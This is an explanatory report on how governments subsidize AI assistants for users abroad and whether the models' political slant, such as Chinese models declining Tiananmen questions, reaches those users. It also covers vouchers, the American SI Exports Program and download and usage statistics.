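# Subsidized AI assistants abroad and whose values reach their users

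## What subsidized AI access abroad is, and how it could carry values

An AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent, built on a large language model, that answers questions and does tasks for a user. Subsidized AI access abroad means that a government lowers what people in other countries pay for such an assistant or for the model underneath it. The government can do this through public money, credit, computing power, diplomacy or training. A company's low price counts as a subsidy in this sense only if its government bears part of the cost. China and the United States both have such programmes. Much of their competition concerns the Global South, a loose diplomatic term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

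Assistants also explain politics, so subsidizing them raises a question about values. A student in Nairobi might ask a free assistant what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing. In Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025), a survivor of the massacre and a younger scholar tried roughly this. They used two American models, ChatGPT-4.0 and Grok 3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, according to the text in Yibao. Both Chinese models refused to answer. They refused again when the testers posed as a parent whose daughter had asked about 1989 and who wanted advice on avoiding the subject. On the Cultural Revolution, ERNIE Bot followed the official line, while DeepSeek still would not engage.

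So the answer the student gets depends on whose model it is, but the developer's home country doesn't fully determine it. In a later comparison by the AI vendor Opper, DeepSeek V4 Pro declined to answer the Tiananmen question, while two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, gave detailed accounts, as the American models did. The comparison was a single run, so it shows that some Chinese models can answer in detail but not how common this is.

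### How an assistant is made

Developers build assistants in stages, and a political slant can enter at several of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on specialised chips. During post-training, developers show the model good answers, reward the responses that people prefer, penalise others, and teach it what to decline. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around the model GPT-5.

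The bulk text used in training can slant a model's answers even if nobody at the company wants it to. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on state-scripted text. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the baseline model had called the country an autocracy. *Model Audit*, a comparison of American and Chinese commercial models, found that all of them described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. State media in the Chinese-language training text is a plausible cause, but comparing answers cannot establish it.

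Filters leave a different trace. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how users of DeepSeek's app watched it write out its reasoning on a sensitive question, then delete everything and display a message that it could not answer. One would expect this from a filter that sits outside the model and reads the text as it appears.

Whether the filter reaches a user abroad depends on how the supplier delivers the model. A hosted service runs on the supplier's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. The supplier can change the filter or the model at any time, and can cut off a country. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and anyone may download them, run the model and retrain it. News reports often call these models "open source", but most developers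 do not publish the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that release is irreversible. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction.

A downloaded model therefore runs without the supplier's filter but keeps whatever training put into its weights. ChinaFile found that running DeepSeek locally avoids most of the censorship in the official app, but some bias remains and is hard to remove. Amazon's cloud business provides a middle case by offering a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on a service controlled by an American company.

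### What can travel with a model

Content policies are the most visible way an AI assistant can carry values. A content policy is a set of rules, made by law or by the developer, on what a model may say or help with, and users encounter it when the model refuses a request. Researchers count these refusals in censorship audits, where they ask several models the same sensitive questions and compare the responses. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots frequently decline to answer questions on topics Beijing considers sensitive.

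Political framing is the selection, wording and judgement with which an answer presents a political matter. It is harder to catch than a refusal because a slanted answer can still be fluent and polite, and a count of refusals would miss it. One example comes from Sunflower, a system for Ugandan languages that the non-profit Sunbird AI built with the Ugandan government on Qwen-3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower each question three times in Luganda. Its answers on Taiwanese history were balanced, but others described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of the country's human rights record and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator.

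The same test suggests that not every slant in a model's answers comes from the original developer. When asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower gave an answer that cited their hard work and the need to attract talent. Answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models freely mention that the salaries are controversial, so that particular slant most likely entered in Uganda.

Norms are what people and governments come to think acceptable, including the rules they want for AI itself. They can change without a chatbot's influence. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes Chinese-sponsored resolutions at the United Nations, training workshops for officials and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, all of which promote a state-centred view of how to govern AI. Technical standards can also spread norms. According to Semafor, Chinese firms helped shape UN standards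 on facial recognition that many developing countries then adopted. But countries can buy the product without accepting the norm. Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI selectively and attended the workshops without endorsing Beijing's wider programme. Semafor reports that the new organization had 29 member countries by July 2026, so Basu's finding is already somewhat out of date on institutional support, though membership is little evidence of what those countries will write into law.

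### Two views of cheap models

In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, published in the magazine Noema, Gardels reports the case for worry made by Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain and former chief scientist at Baidu. Chinese companies publish strong models for free, while leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones, so countries that want an open alternative adopt Chinese models. Ng thinks these are already well ahead across Africa. He compares AI with Hollywood, which carried American ideas of liberty abroad through stories. A model's answer to a question about Tiananmen will reflect the values of the country it comes from, so wide distribution becomes a source of influence. Ng adds that Washington helped Chinese models spread when it temporarily shut off foreign access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic,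 because governments saw that a hosted service can be withdrawn, which downloaded weights cannot.

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, extend the argument to models that never repeat official propaganda. They suggest that small design choices could consistently make China look good and the United States look bad, and that schools are the most exposed setting. They want to persuade Washington to promote American AI abroad, and this part of their case is about what could happen. Neither they nor Ng measured anyone's beliefs.

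The opposing view starts with the people who cannot afford expensive models. Times Higher Education points out that a subscription of $10 to $20 a month can be prohibitive for students and teachers in developing countries. Small companies can face much higher costs. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) that the Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons spent about $25,000 developing and maintaining a tool that searches legal records, using a Chinese open model. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million. Sources outside China also support the underlying point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in low-resource regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits without open weights, and Sunbird's chief executive said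 at Sunflower's launch that big technology companies will never cover Uganda's smaller languages because there is no money in them.

Supporters of this view can accept that Chinese models are not neutral. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Gardels that every culture's models will censor something: criticism of the Party in China, sensitive speech on race and gender in the West, blasphemy in the Islamic world. In ChinaFile, Yaqiu Wang, who studies free expression at the University of Chicago, calls this kind of comparison a false equivalence. She argues that American restrictions mostly serve safety and are in principle open to public debate, whereas the Chinese state imposes its rules and allows no appeal. Her distinction concerns who makes the rules and who can contest them. How much the models' answers differ is a separate question that can be tested.

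The two camps are partly arguing about different things, since a cheap model can help a Ugandan farmer and have a slant at the same time. In practice, they disagree because they compare these models with different alternatives. Ng compares a Chinese model with an American one, but for many of the users in question the realistic alternative is a worse assistant or none.

### Soft power, intent and influence

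Ng calls the effect he fears "soft power". The American political scientist Joseph Nye first published the concept in 1990 in *Soft power*, as he recalls in Nye (2021). Nye defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants. A state can do this by threatening others, paying them, or making them want what it wants, and soft power is the third of these. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he compared the three to sticks, carrots and honey.

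By this definition a subsidy is an inducement. Free access becomes soft power only if it makes the giver more attractive, and Nye doubted that money does this by itself. He told the Harvard Kennedy School that China's large spending on infrastructure abroad came with terms that provoked resentment. He also observed that aid wins little goodwill if nobody knows who sent it. This is a problem for the theory of AI as soft power, since a farmer who uses Sunflower in Luganda may never learn that it is built on an Alibaba model. Attraction requires users to know the model's origin, but slanted answers can influence them without that knowledge, and probably work better that way, so they fit Nye's idea of attraction poorly. The two effects need separate study, even though commentators call both soft power.

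There is plenty of evidence of intent. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note that the U.S. and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models, and the U.S. plan calls for them to be "founded on American values". In *China's AI Gambit*, Liu, a Chinese robotics researcher, proposes exporting open models and their accompanying standards to project power, much as the United States did with internet protocols. This is his own proposal, not government policy.

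None of this shows that anyone abroad has changed their mind. Resources and plans are a poor guide to outcomes, which *Hard Decisions on Soft Power* (Nye and Wang, 2009) illustrates with the fall of France in 1940, when Britain and France had more tanks than Germany. Soft power is at most a source of influence. Showing attraction requires polls or focus groups, while showing influence requires evidence that beliefs or policies changed and some reason to think they would not have changed anyway.

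### The chain from subsidy to influence

For a subsidized assistant to spread a state's values through its answers, five things have to hold in turn.

1. **Subsidy.** State support lowers the price that foreign users pay. The link breaks if the price would have been just as low without it. Chinese firms have commercial reasons to be cheap: Lu and Winter-Levy cite price wars alongside government backing, and a product director at the Chinese developer Z.AI has explained that free models enlarge the market for its paid services.

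2. **Adoption.** The lower price brings regular users. Downloads that nobody runs would break this link, and so would users who chose the model for other reasons. Ernest Mwebaze, who developed Sunflower, picked Qwen after testing American and Chinese models partly because it handled Ugandan languages better, according to Xinhua.

3. **Slant in the model.** The answers lean in a direction that one can trace to the state's or the developer's rules. If models from elsewhere give much the same answers, or if the lean comes from text that every developer uses, the subsidy has bought nothing distinctive.

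4. **Slant that survives local use.** The lean persists after someone else hosts, filters or retrains the model. It fails where a local host leaves the supplier's filter behind and the weights themselves answer freely. The China analyst Samm Sacks, whom Semafor cites, argues that some Chinese models used overseas do answer questions that might be blocked at home.

5. **Change in belief or policy.** Users come to think differently, or governments act differently, because of the answers. This breaks if people disbelieve the assistant, already agreed with it, or never raise politics at all. Business customers are likelier to ask where their order is than to ask about Taiwan, as the technology editor Carl Franzen told ChinaFile.

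A finding about one link in the chain is weak evidence about the next. An audit may find a strong slant in a model that hardly anyone consults on politics, and a popular model may have lost its slant by the time it reaches users in Kampala. Norms can also spread without the middle links. An official who learns how to regulate AI at a workshop in Shanghai may bring those rules home without ever asking a Chinese assistant a political question.

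## Who pays for cheap AI abroad

Training a model and answering questions with it both take expensive computers, so somebody pays for every free AI assistant. The payer may be a government, the developer's investors or other customers, or whoever hosts the model. Government money may not lower the price for users. If a city grant only raises a developer's profit, for example, a student in Nairobi pays the same as before.

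The effect of a subsidy abroad depends on which costs it covers. Development costs, such as training and salaries, come before anyone uses the model, while running costs come with every answer. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a company in Nairobi gets the development work for free, but it still has to buy or rent machines and pay its own electricity bill, so cheap power in China doesn't help it. Cheap power could help people who use the developer's own hosted service, if it runs on computers in China and the developer passes on the savings.

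### What Chinese governments pay for

Much of the documented money comes from Chinese cities and provinces. They mainly give companies computing vouchers, which the companies redeem for data-centre time to train or run models. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), by the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, puts the typical voucher at about $140,000 to $200,000. Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

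Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan (about $139 million) in July 2025. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), 600 million yuan was for computing and would cover up to 30 percent of a company's rental bill. Another 300 million was for organisations that use someone else's language model, with a limit of half the contract value or 5 million yuan. The remaining 100 million was for collections of training data. The city has since added subsidies of up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) for companies that lease computing power to build industrial models and agents, according to Yicai Global (2026).

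Local governments have also cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Much of the discount may only offset the extra electricity these chips use. Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. Trivium China (2025), a policy consultancy, notes that the discounts followed complaints from technology groups about the cost of using chips from Huawei and Cambricon, most of which are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. If a Chinese chip needed twice the electricity of an Nvidia chip for the same work, halving the electricity rate would only bring the bill down to what the Nvidia chip would incur at the full rate.

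Some of the most generous subsidies go to buyers in China. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, opened a platform that subsidizes purchases of model services by up to 65 percent, on top of a bulk discount. Only enterprises operating in the zone are eligible, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). Kenyan customers therefore pay the full price. They might gain indirectly if extra sales in Beijing help a developer recover its training costs, though nobody has shown this happens.

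State investment is harder to classify. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) mentions a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about 60 times the size of the 2025 voucher package. If such a fund buys shares on terms a private investor would accept, it gives the company no subsidy, but if it tolerates losses that private investors would not, the state is paying for part of the low price. Outsiders can rarely tell which is happening.

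The voucher terms cover cost shares, ceilings and eligibility. Beijing can influence content without them because its regulators already set rules for AI services in China. Basu warns that a model from a China-based company might automatically censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever someone deploys it. The same risk would apply to a developer that never redeemed a voucher.

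### China's offers to other governments

Beijing spends more directly abroad on training and institutions. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. People's Daily Online's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that China also promised to develop AI application cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The pledges extend the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Beijing launched in 2024.

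Spread evenly over five years, 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or ten per country if a hundred countries take part. That is enough to reach many of the officials who write AI rules or buy AI systems, but it does not make an assistant cheaper for the general public. China presumably has most say over what its courses teach, but no comparable say over what a trainee's government later does. Centres of this kind already exist for the BRICS countries and for Laos, so researchers should be able to study what graduates do when they go home.

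At the same conference Xi announced the creation of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal. The agreement's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023.

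WAICO is a forum for negotiating rules and does not directly lower anyone's bill. Basu, writing two months before the launch, expected China to use it to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations. Chatham House, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, reports that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. It also points out that China's calls for human control of AI effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Members might adopt some of that thinking, but signing the founding agreement does not subject a Brazilian chatbot to Chinese rules on speech.

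Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 just before the conference, and users can run it for much less than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that without such models, Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support. If so, the companies' low prices help the state's diplomacy, whether or not the state subsidized them.

Xi went further in September 2026 at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026), drawing on a post by the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, reports that China offered to lead an open-source AI community, support cooperation on large language models, and run seminars and courses. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) lists this as one of five proposals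 on trade and technology. Stan (2026) observed in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* that Xi made the offer while Beijing was considering curbs on its own models. The offer was not a funded programme. Since anyone can already download many Chinese models, the community would help most in member countries that lack the staff to adapt them.

### The American SI Exports Program

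Washington's main programme is aimed at governments and large customers. In Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the order's goals as extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program that October and later renamed it the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout.

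The programme works through groups of companies. Under International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each group, or consortium, has to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
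5. applications for uses such as education, health care or government administration.

An American "anchor" company leads the consortium and submits the proposal, which must name at least one target country or region but need not name a buyer. The Commerce Department consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, then decides whether the package serves the national interest. If it does, the package goes on a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. A buyer can take only some of the layers.

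Commerce received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, and officials warned that they were short of staff (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). In mid-November the department named a first group of 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and some lead more than one (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). A second phase opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a particular deal, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

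A chosen consortium gets help from American diplomats, priority in export reviews, and priority referrals to federal agencies that offer finance. Applicants could ask for support including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance. But the International Trade Administration guarantees neither financing nor an export licence, and each lending agency applies its own standards. The foreign buyer still pays for the package. Whether the programme subsidizes that buyer depends on the later deal. A federal loan below market rates would be a subsidy, while an embassy introduction lowers the seller's costs but may not lower the price.

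Faster export reviews are an odd sort of benefit, because Washington imposed the reviews itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a similar benefit, an agreement that allows tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to go to Qatar. Permission to buy is valuable when the seller's government controls supply, but it doesn't lower the price.

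The programme selects models by ownership and origin. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds a model's intellectual property. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but not if the developer comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's country may supply the model for that market. The call for proposals sets no test for how a model answers political questions, so the companies decide how their models answer them.

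Officials do talk about values. When the Commerce Department invited proposals, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in the International Trade Administration announcement that he hoped the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Some supporters of AI exports think this is a poor way to sell them. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, advised the department to talk about economic and security benefits instead. Omaar works at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the United States to export more AI.

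There is also some doubt about whether the programme changes anything. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published before the June deadline, argues that it risks claiming credit for deals that American companies would have closed anyway. It proposes a test of additionality, meaning whether federal support changes what happens. Its example is a data centre in South Korea, the first project that officials promoted under the programme. South Korea is a close ally and already has American suppliers. Just Security wanted Commerce to publish a list of priority markets and to ask each applicant which obstacle was blocking a deal and how federal help would remove it.

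Commerce's call for proposals favours markets where American involvement could sway a buyer who is choosing between American technology and a product from a country of concern. However, the department may approve a package for any foreign market, and applicants make the case for their own. The 78 applications don't show whether the companies need help, since they have good reason to apply either way. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce, whose consortium won a place, says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme could still take Salesforce somewhere new. Once deals close, someone could judge whether the programme opened new markets by comparing the deals with what the same companies were selling before.

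Just Security also warns that an official American label may put buyers off. France's decision to host government health data on Microsoft's cloud set off years of controversy over possible American access, and France eventually switched to a domestic supplier. This objection applies less to China's open-weight models because a government can run them on its own machines.

### Company giveaways and other states' offers

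Consumers are more likely to get cheap AI through a company promotion than through a government programme. In India, three American companies gave away paid plans in 2025. In July, Perplexity offered a free year to customers of the telecom operator Airtel. From the end of October, Google offered eligible Reliance Jio customers 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, and in early November OpenAI began giving new users a free year of ChatGPT Go. Under the original terms, OpenAI's first free years ended in November 2026, and Google's first free periods will end in spring 2027.

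The companies and their telecom partners pay for these offers, presumably hoping that users will pay later or that a large user base will prove valuable in other ways. Neither the US nor the Indian government pays, so the offers are not state-backed subsidies, though an Indian student may get more from one of them than from anything available through the Commerce Department. The companies' content policies and Indian law govern the assistants' answers.

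OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is a mixed case. In coordination with the US government, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their citizens, but it expected partner countries to share the cost and to invest in its infrastructure elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. American diplomatic backing makes such a deal a subsidy under a broad definition, but the citizens' own government may well be paying for their cheap access. A government that pays for an adapted assistant is also well placed to ask for changes in what the assistant will discuss.

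The state funding behind Gulf and Russian models is clearer. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, develops the open-weight Falcon models, and in November 2025 the Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. That same month Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, published the weights of large GigaChat models. As with Chinese models, anyone can download these for free and pay only to run them. American companies also release free models. Chatham House cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, and Nvidia has an obvious commercial motive, since people who run free models need chips.

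### Do state subsidies explain Chinese prices?

Published evidence does little to show that state support is the main reason Chinese AI is cheap, though politicians and commentators often attribute the low prices to the Chinese state. To be the main reason, the support would have to be large compared with the price gap, reach the product that foreigners use, and come before prices fell. The evidence for each of these conditions is weak, but it does not rule out unpublished support.

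Shanghai's computing voucher covers at most 30 percent of the cost of renting computing power. If rent were a developer's only cost and it passed on the whole saving, a $10 service would cost $7. If electricity made up a fifth of running costs, halving the tariff would cut those costs by 10 percent. Sentai Simons's estimates for his Kenyan legal search tool imply at least a forty-fold cost difference between a Chinese open model and a commercial American service. His figures compare running an open model with paying for a closed one, so they overstate the gap between two hosted services. Even so, rent and electricity discounts of this size could explain only a small part of the gap. The whole 2025 voucher package was worth about 0.2 percent of what the city estimates its AI sector generated that year.

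Open weights make it possible to test whether subsidized running costs explain a Chinese model's low price. A host in Virginia or Nairobi that runs the model pays local prices for chips and power. If such hosts can match the developer's price and still make money, subsidized running costs in China cannot be the reason the model is cheap. DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that suggest they could. It counted the chips that served its models over 24 hours and valued them at a market rent of $2 per chip per hour, for a total of $87,072. The answers would have brought in $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged its full R1 price for all of them. It earned much less because its app was free and it offered discounts. The calculation also leaves out training and salaries, but the figures imply that the list price was well above the unsubsidized cost of running the model.

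Prices in China collapsed in May 2024, more than a year before Shanghai's package and the electricity discounts of late 2025. ByteDance launched a model at a price it said was 99 percent below the industry norm, and Alibaba responded with cuts of up to 97 percent. Some cities were already subsidizing computing with vouchers by then, but competition for customers is the simpler explanation for cuts so steep and so close together.

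Efficient design also lowers costs. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it produces, so each answer needs far less computing than the model's size suggests. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, can lower development costs by sparing the developer some of the expense of working out good answers itself. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, American companies and their investors, not the Chinese state, have paid for some of the development.

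Companies may also sell at a loss to win customers. Developers who give away weights hope to sell hosting and other services later, as the Z.AI director quoted earlier explained, and until then their investors cover the losses. The state could matter most here, because some of those investors are public funds. The 60-billion-yuan fund is large enough to keep several developers going through years of low prices, but proving that it does so would require company accounts that show who covers the losses and on what terms.

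Chinese models are probably cheap mostly for commercial reasons, with public money contributing an uncertain share. State support may do more to keep Chinese developers in business while they lack the best chips than to lower the price of any one answer. American consumer giveaways also seem commercially motivated, and the SI Exports Program is too new to have had a measurable effect on prices.

| Channel | Who pays | Who receives the benefit | State control of content |
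|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open weights | Developers and their investors, some of them public; the user pays for hosting | Anyone who downloads the model | Chinese rules can shape training, but not what others change later |
| Chinese computing vouchers and cheap power | Cities and provinces | Developers and data centres; foreign users of hosted services if savings reach them | Through general regulation, not the subsidy |
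| Vouchers for buying model services | Shanghai and Beijing E-Town | Local buyers | No added control over answers abroad |
| Chinese training places and cooperation centres | Chinese government | Trainees and partner institutions | Influence over courses, not over assistants' answers |
| WAICO and the BRICS open-source proposal | China as host or lead, possibly with other members | Member governments and developers | Influence over shared norms |
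| American SI Exports Program | The buyer, sometimes with federal finance; Washington pays for promotion | American sellers and their foreign customers | Rules on ownership and security, none on political answers |
| Free plans in India | American companies and telecom partners | Consumers | Company policy and Indian law |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI and the partner government | The partner's institutions and citizens | The partner may negotiate changes |
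| Gulf and Russian open weights | Abu Dhabi's government; state-controlled Sberbank | Anyone who downloads the model | The state owns or controls the developer |

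## Who uses the cheap models, and how that is measured

Chinese open models account for about half of the AI use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use more than 400 models through one interface. A year earlier, their share was below a quarter. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, 19 of the 25 most-downloaded open models are Chinese. The New York Times published these figures in August 2026, and Chinese state media soon repeated them, as in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026).

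Damar Juniarto, who runs an independent AI research institute in Indonesia, has worked with students at ten universities there. He told The Wire China that none of them used Qwen or DeepSeek daily and that they relied mainly on ChatGPT. His observation is informal, but it is compatible with the New York Times figures, which measure downloads and developer traffic, not how many people use the models.

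### Downloads

Hugging Face records a download when a person or program retrieves a model's files. The files may go into a product with a million users or sit unused on a laptop. An automated system can also fetch the same files each time it starts, so one user can produce many downloads.

Most of the downloaded models are not assistants. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The leader, with 255 million downloads, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can search text by meaning. It can't hold a conversation. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), models with fewer than a billion weights make up 83 percent of all downloads for which the size is known, and models with more than 100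 billion, such as DeepSeek's V3, make up 1 percent.

National shares of downloads also need to be read with care. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 percent over the previous year, more than any other country's. It also attributes about half of all downloads to individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. If both figures covered the same downloads, only about 9 percent would remain for the United States and everyone else, so they probably cover different periods or different sets of models. The report's historical graph comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which compiled weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The direction of change is still fairly clear. The Wire China reports that American models' share fell from 60 percent to 16 percent in about four years.

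Derivatives are a somewhat better sign of use, because someone has to retrain or convert the original model to make one. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) cites more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, against 83,000 for Google's models. The count for Qwen had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it included other platforms. Most derivatives probably have few users, since about 86 percent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

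### Developer traffic

OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use, since they include only requests that a model has answered. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, so one program that writes software all night can add more to the total than thousands of people asking short questions.

Counting tokens also gives cheap models a larger share than counting spending would. Kimi costs about $3.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to 彼得斯 (2026) in Foreign Policy. If developers split their output tokens evenly between Kimi and Claude at those prices, Kimi would earn only about 12 percent of the money. Many companies deliberately save the expensive model for hard problems, so a cheap model with half the tokens may do a much smaller share of the work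 that customers value most.

OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they want to switch easily between suppliers, whereas a company that uses only Claude or GPT can buy it directly. Fortune (2026), which found Chinese models in all of the top five places at one point in mid-July, cautions that the rankings reflect developer circles. As a rough comparison, open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. That figure includes open models from every country, so the share for Chinese open models was almost certainly smaller.

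Subscription records can undercount the use of Chinese models. ChinaFile cites an estimate by Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 American business customers, that 0.1 percent of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. The estimate would miss companies that downloaded the weights, because they pay DeepSeek nothing.

None of these measures counts the customers of companies that use the models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. An Airbnb guest who asks for a refund might get an answer from a Chinese model without knowing it.

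### Daily users

Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts from anonymised data that Microsoft's own products collect, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The adjustments probably matter most in Africa, where many people go online only by phone and Microsoft has less data on what they do.

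The newest edition estimates that 18.8 percent of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). By this estimate, about five in six working-age people in the Global South did not use generative AI from any country.

Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's share of the AI market in each country come from the January 2026 edition of its report, which covers the second half of 2025. ClickOrlando (2026) lists 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, and The Decoder adds 43 percent in Russia. Overall AI use was low in Belarus and Cuba. If one Cuban in ten used AI, for example, a 49 percent share would mean that about one in twenty used DeepSeek.

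American services face restrictions in most of the places where DeepSeek did best abroad. DeepSeek also did well where Chinese phone makers such as Huawei had made it the default chatbot. Its use in Africa was two to four times that of other regions, which Microsoft (2026) attributes to promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. But its share of users in Africa could still be small. If DeepSeek had 3 percent of users elsewhere, four times that would be 12 percent, and African users would still be about seven times as likely to choose something else.

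Chinese apps can also attract many new users quickly. Moonshot's Kimi app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after the release of Kimi K3, about 86,000 of them in the United States, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Fortune (2026). Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions. In August 2025, the investment firm a16z found that 22 of the 50 most-used AI apps were Chinese and that 19 of those had most of their users outside China, according to ChinaFile. However, that list included photo and video editors, which are unlikely to describe politics.

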